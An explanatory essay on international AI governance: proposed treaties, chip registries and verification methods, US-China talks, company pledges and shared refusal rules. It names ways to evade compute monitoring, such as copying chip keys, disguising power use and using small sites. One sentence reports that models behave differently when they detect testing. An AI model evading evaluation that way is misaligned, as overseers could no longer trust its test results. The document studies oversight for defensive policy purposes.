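This disagreement depends on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent and how much a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe. To use invented numbers, suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to about 6 million more deaths. If the delay made a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people 0.1 percentage points less likely, it would save 8 million lives on average.

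On these numbers, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies the delay, but a pause might not reduce the risk at all. A less careful developer could take the lead, or companies could stockpile chips during the pause and rush ahead once it ended. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about a treaty.

### What the main proposals would limit

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, is the easiest thing to limit. A typical large training run might achieve 40 per cent of its chips' top speed. At this rate, about 3,250 of Nvidia's H100s would take three months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

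*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The agreement would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the cap. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced the agreement.

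Other proposals would base restrictions on what a model can do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends audits for developers above a compute threshold. Under its proposal, a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

A third approach is to restrict AI that does AI research, since such AI could speed up everything else. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) would ban superintelligence for 20 years and forbid the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed a milder rule, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

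The proposals also differ on enforcement. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues suggest an international organisation that certifies countries' regulations. Members would refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries or import goods made with AI from them. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, this would put little pressure on outsiders until most large economies had joined. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do without a treaty body. They expect that a country that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI would sabotage the project, and they think this threat could deter such attempts.

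| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | Training compute | Any run above 10²⁴ operations | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The most advanced models | Audits that find unacceptable risk | A network of AI safety institutes |
| Miotti and colleagues | Superintelligence and AI that improves AI | The ban applies from the start | National regulators and international bodies |
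| Trager and colleagues | Civilian AI that falls below agreed standards | A country fails certification | Other countries, by restricting trade |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's bid for dominance | A project that looks threatening | Each rival, by sabotage |

A compute cap is the easiest of these limits to define and check, but it gets weaker as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for three years, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 4 × 10²³. The treaty would have to keep lowering its cap or restrict research on better methods, and a ban on publishing ideas would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

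Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger itself. However, a developer can test a model only after at least part of the training, when someone could already steal it. The tests are also unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al.) states that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

A limit on automated research would address the speed problem most directly, but it would be the hardest for outsiders to check, because an AI agent improving a training program looks much like an agent doing any other programming. Inspectors would need access to a company's internal records and staff. A compute cap combined with inspections therefore seems the most realistic starting point, even though compute is a poor measure of danger.

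### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't check how a country uses its chips until they know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each one as it left the factory. For chips already in use, governments would declare their stocks, and inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras that would show if anyone moved them.

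Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 km away. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem nearer. However, someone who extracted the key could put it in another device at the approved location and have that device reply instead.

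Part of this technology exists. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A treaty would need a version that owners could not switch off.

Chips that governments have already lost track of would be a serious problem. One per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers have moved could perform 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks if it were gathered in one place. A chip register started today would need a long period of declarations and searches before anyone could trust it.

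### Checking what the chips are doing

Once the chips were registered, each data centre could log the jobs run on them. Inspectors would pick logged jobs at random and re-run parts of them to check that the results matched. If 1 per cent of the log entries were false, checking 300 random entries in this way would catch at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Inspectors aim to show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chips' work over three months. The remaining 5 per cent is 45,000 chip-days, enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well below a cap of 10²⁵. But ten such data centres could together exceed the cap in their unexplained time, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps across the whole country.

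Re-running a job means giving inspectors the code, which may contain valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. Nobody has built one, and they say it would be very difficult.

Inspectors could use electricity meters to check whether chips are busy without seeing any code. Training also often produces a different pattern of power use from answering users' questions. A government could disguise the pattern, for example by running other work at the same time, so Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be reliable against a determined state. A small site might also escape notice. With 325 H100s, it could reach 10²⁴ operations in three months while using roughly half a megawatt, including cooling.

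Limits on network connections look more promising. Groups of chips repeatedly exchange large updates to the model during training, while a text answer is only a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything outside. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up), one full update at 2 bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at 1 megabyte a second would take more than two days, and ordinary training sends updates far more often than that. The same connection could still carry text answers for many users.

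This method needs only small changes to existing equipment, but training techniques that exchange updates less often would weaken it. It may also have become less useful since 2024, because developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, looks like ordinary use and needs little outside communication.

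Future chips could come with a secure processor that performs these checks automatically. It might save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job, or control which other chips it can connect to. A protective case would destroy the chip if someone tried to tamper with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

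Governments might not trust such a device. The chip's owner has unlimited time to tamper with it, and an army would worry about a foreign-made processor that can disable a data centre. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing under $1,000 to attack the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors. They also showed that the attack undermined the protections Nvidia sells for keeping work on its chips confidential. Scher and Thiergart had suggested using those protections to let one country test another's model without seeing its contents.

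People can reveal violations that monitoring equipment cannot detect. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection did more to expose the Soviet germ-weapons programme than any inspection visit. A treaty could let inspectors interview engineers and protect those who report violations. This could uncover secret research and hidden chips as well as forbidden training. It would work less well if a government chose a small, loyal team and threatened their families. California's law on advanced AI already protects some company whistleblowers, but no international scheme exists.

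| Method | What it can detect | What it could miss | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Declared chips that have moved or disappeared | Chips smuggled or hidden earlier | No international registry |
| Location reports from chips | Chips far from their approved site | Chips whose secret keys someone has copied | Optional software only |
| Data-centre inspection | False declarations and unexplained chip time | Undeclared sites | Possible now with the owner's consent |
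| Power readings | Large sites and unusual activity | Small sites and disguised work | Meters exist, but reliable methods of telling jobs apart do not |
| Network limits | Attempts to link many groups of chips | Training that needs little communication | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Work on chips without one, or after successful tampering | Still a design in 2024 |
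| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | Small, loyal or frightened teams | National protections in some places |

Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of development, but they were hopeful because physical access can replace much of the missing technology. Governments could begin an agreement without waiting for better chips if they let inspectors live at their data centres. The main obstacle to an early agreement is therefore political, although a government may refuse access because no safer method exists.

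### How far the nuclear comparison holds

These checks resemble nuclear safeguards, but they track unexplained chip time instead of unaccounted-for nuclear material. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of plants. The scheme has the same weakness as nuclear safeguards, because a government could hide a data centre as Iraq hid its enrichment programme.

The comparison fails for the IAEA's "significant quantity" because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling, as in Toner's imaginary bomb that needs less and less uranium. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for AI computing power, the IAEA's 8 kg would shrink to about 350 grams in three years.

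A trained model is also easy to copy, unlike uranium. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once a copy leaves the data centre, accounting cannot recover it. Stopping a forbidden training run therefore matters more than discovering it a month later.

Michael O'Hanlon, an American participant in the talks that Brookings organises, expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers lack a large, distinctive physical footprint. The biggest data centres are easier to detect because they use as much power as a city. But a treaty banning large training runs would give a government that cheated a reason to spread the work over many small sites, which would be harder to detect.

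Like the Soviet Union and Iran before them, governments facing inspection of their data centres would also fear helping an enemy, because a rival could use a full register of sites to choose what to bomb or hack. They may be especially reluctant to share the register if they expect rivals to adopt the sabotage strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

### What companies have promised

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

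According to ETV Bharat, however, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had independently delayed a model because of safety and security concerns.

Embedded evaluators could see much more than outside testers, including training that a company never announces. But the companies can withdraw their promises, and Altman and Musk have expressed support without agreeing on a pace. Direct agreements between competitors to slow down might also break competition law unless the government approved them.

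On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. It sets no limit on what the companies may build. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and unenforceable in court.

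Some binding rules exist. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models they sell there, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in that group. Developers may still train models above that threshold. The Council of Europe also opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it excludes national defence.

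VOA reports that US Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump's opposition makes such a law unlikely while he is president.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not make the meeting a regular one. They resumed discussions on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed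 on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The incident channel would let each country warn the other quickly if something went badly wrong. But a week after Bessent's statement, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

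The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two ways in one interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the first, people would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would seem to cover a drone choosing a target. In the second, no "major military operation" would begin without a person, which would allow the drone to choose its target without human involvement.

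According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. An observer could not easily tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had put a narrower promise in writing, that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

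The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that the two governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, to be led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place.

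None of these US-Chinese arrangements is legally binding or limits the development of AI, but a warning about a runaway program or a stolen model might still prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Regular talks could also settle technical questions that a treaty would depend on, such as how to test a model. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

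The United States and China are meanwhile competing to lead in AI. Days before the summit, the United States tightened its rules on renting AI chips to Chinese companies, and after the summit Bessent said that America "must stay ahead". Chip controls might make a treaty easier to verify by keeping most chips in fewer countries, but they also give China a reason to suspect that any American proposal to limit computing power is another attempt to hold it back.

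### Starting with terrorists and criminals

Rival countries may find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, because neither has to limit its own power. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI and national security. The participants in these "Track II" talks are outside government, so they cannot commit either country to anything, but they can try out ideas that officials may later adopt.

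In the essays that Brookings published from the talks, Kyle Chan suggests three steps. First, the United States and China could agree on what AI models should refuse to do in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. A terrorist refused by one country's model could not then switch to a less restrictive model from the other. Chan calls this switching "safety arbitrage", and it resembles a buyer trying one DNA supplier after another.

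Second, the governments could share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including the kinds of request they made. Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Third, an emergency line could help if a criminal group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other.

Qi Haotian supports these ideas and thinks they should begin with small practical steps, such as each country adopting similar safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Officials could build trust this way without first settling their political differences. He also warns that governments and private groups overlap, since both use the same companies, researchers and open-source tools.

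That overlap is a particular problem in cybersecurity. The US government accuses Chinese state hackers of breaking into American networks, and Bessent says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. A shared list of suspects could reveal how each country detects intrusions, and one country's criminal might be working for the other's intelligence service. Biology seems a better place to start, because a pandemic would harm both countries and neither government has much to gain from helping an amateur cause one.

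Shared refusal rules would do little about open-weight models once people had downloaded them. The two governments would have to agree on tests to run before models are published, which could affect Chinese companies more because they publish many of the strongest open-weight models. O'Hanlon thinks measures like Chan's make sense but doubts that they will be enough while the major powers are using advanced technology against each other. He suggests that China and Taiwan need a political settlement that both can accept, which would be much harder to achieve than shared refusal rules.
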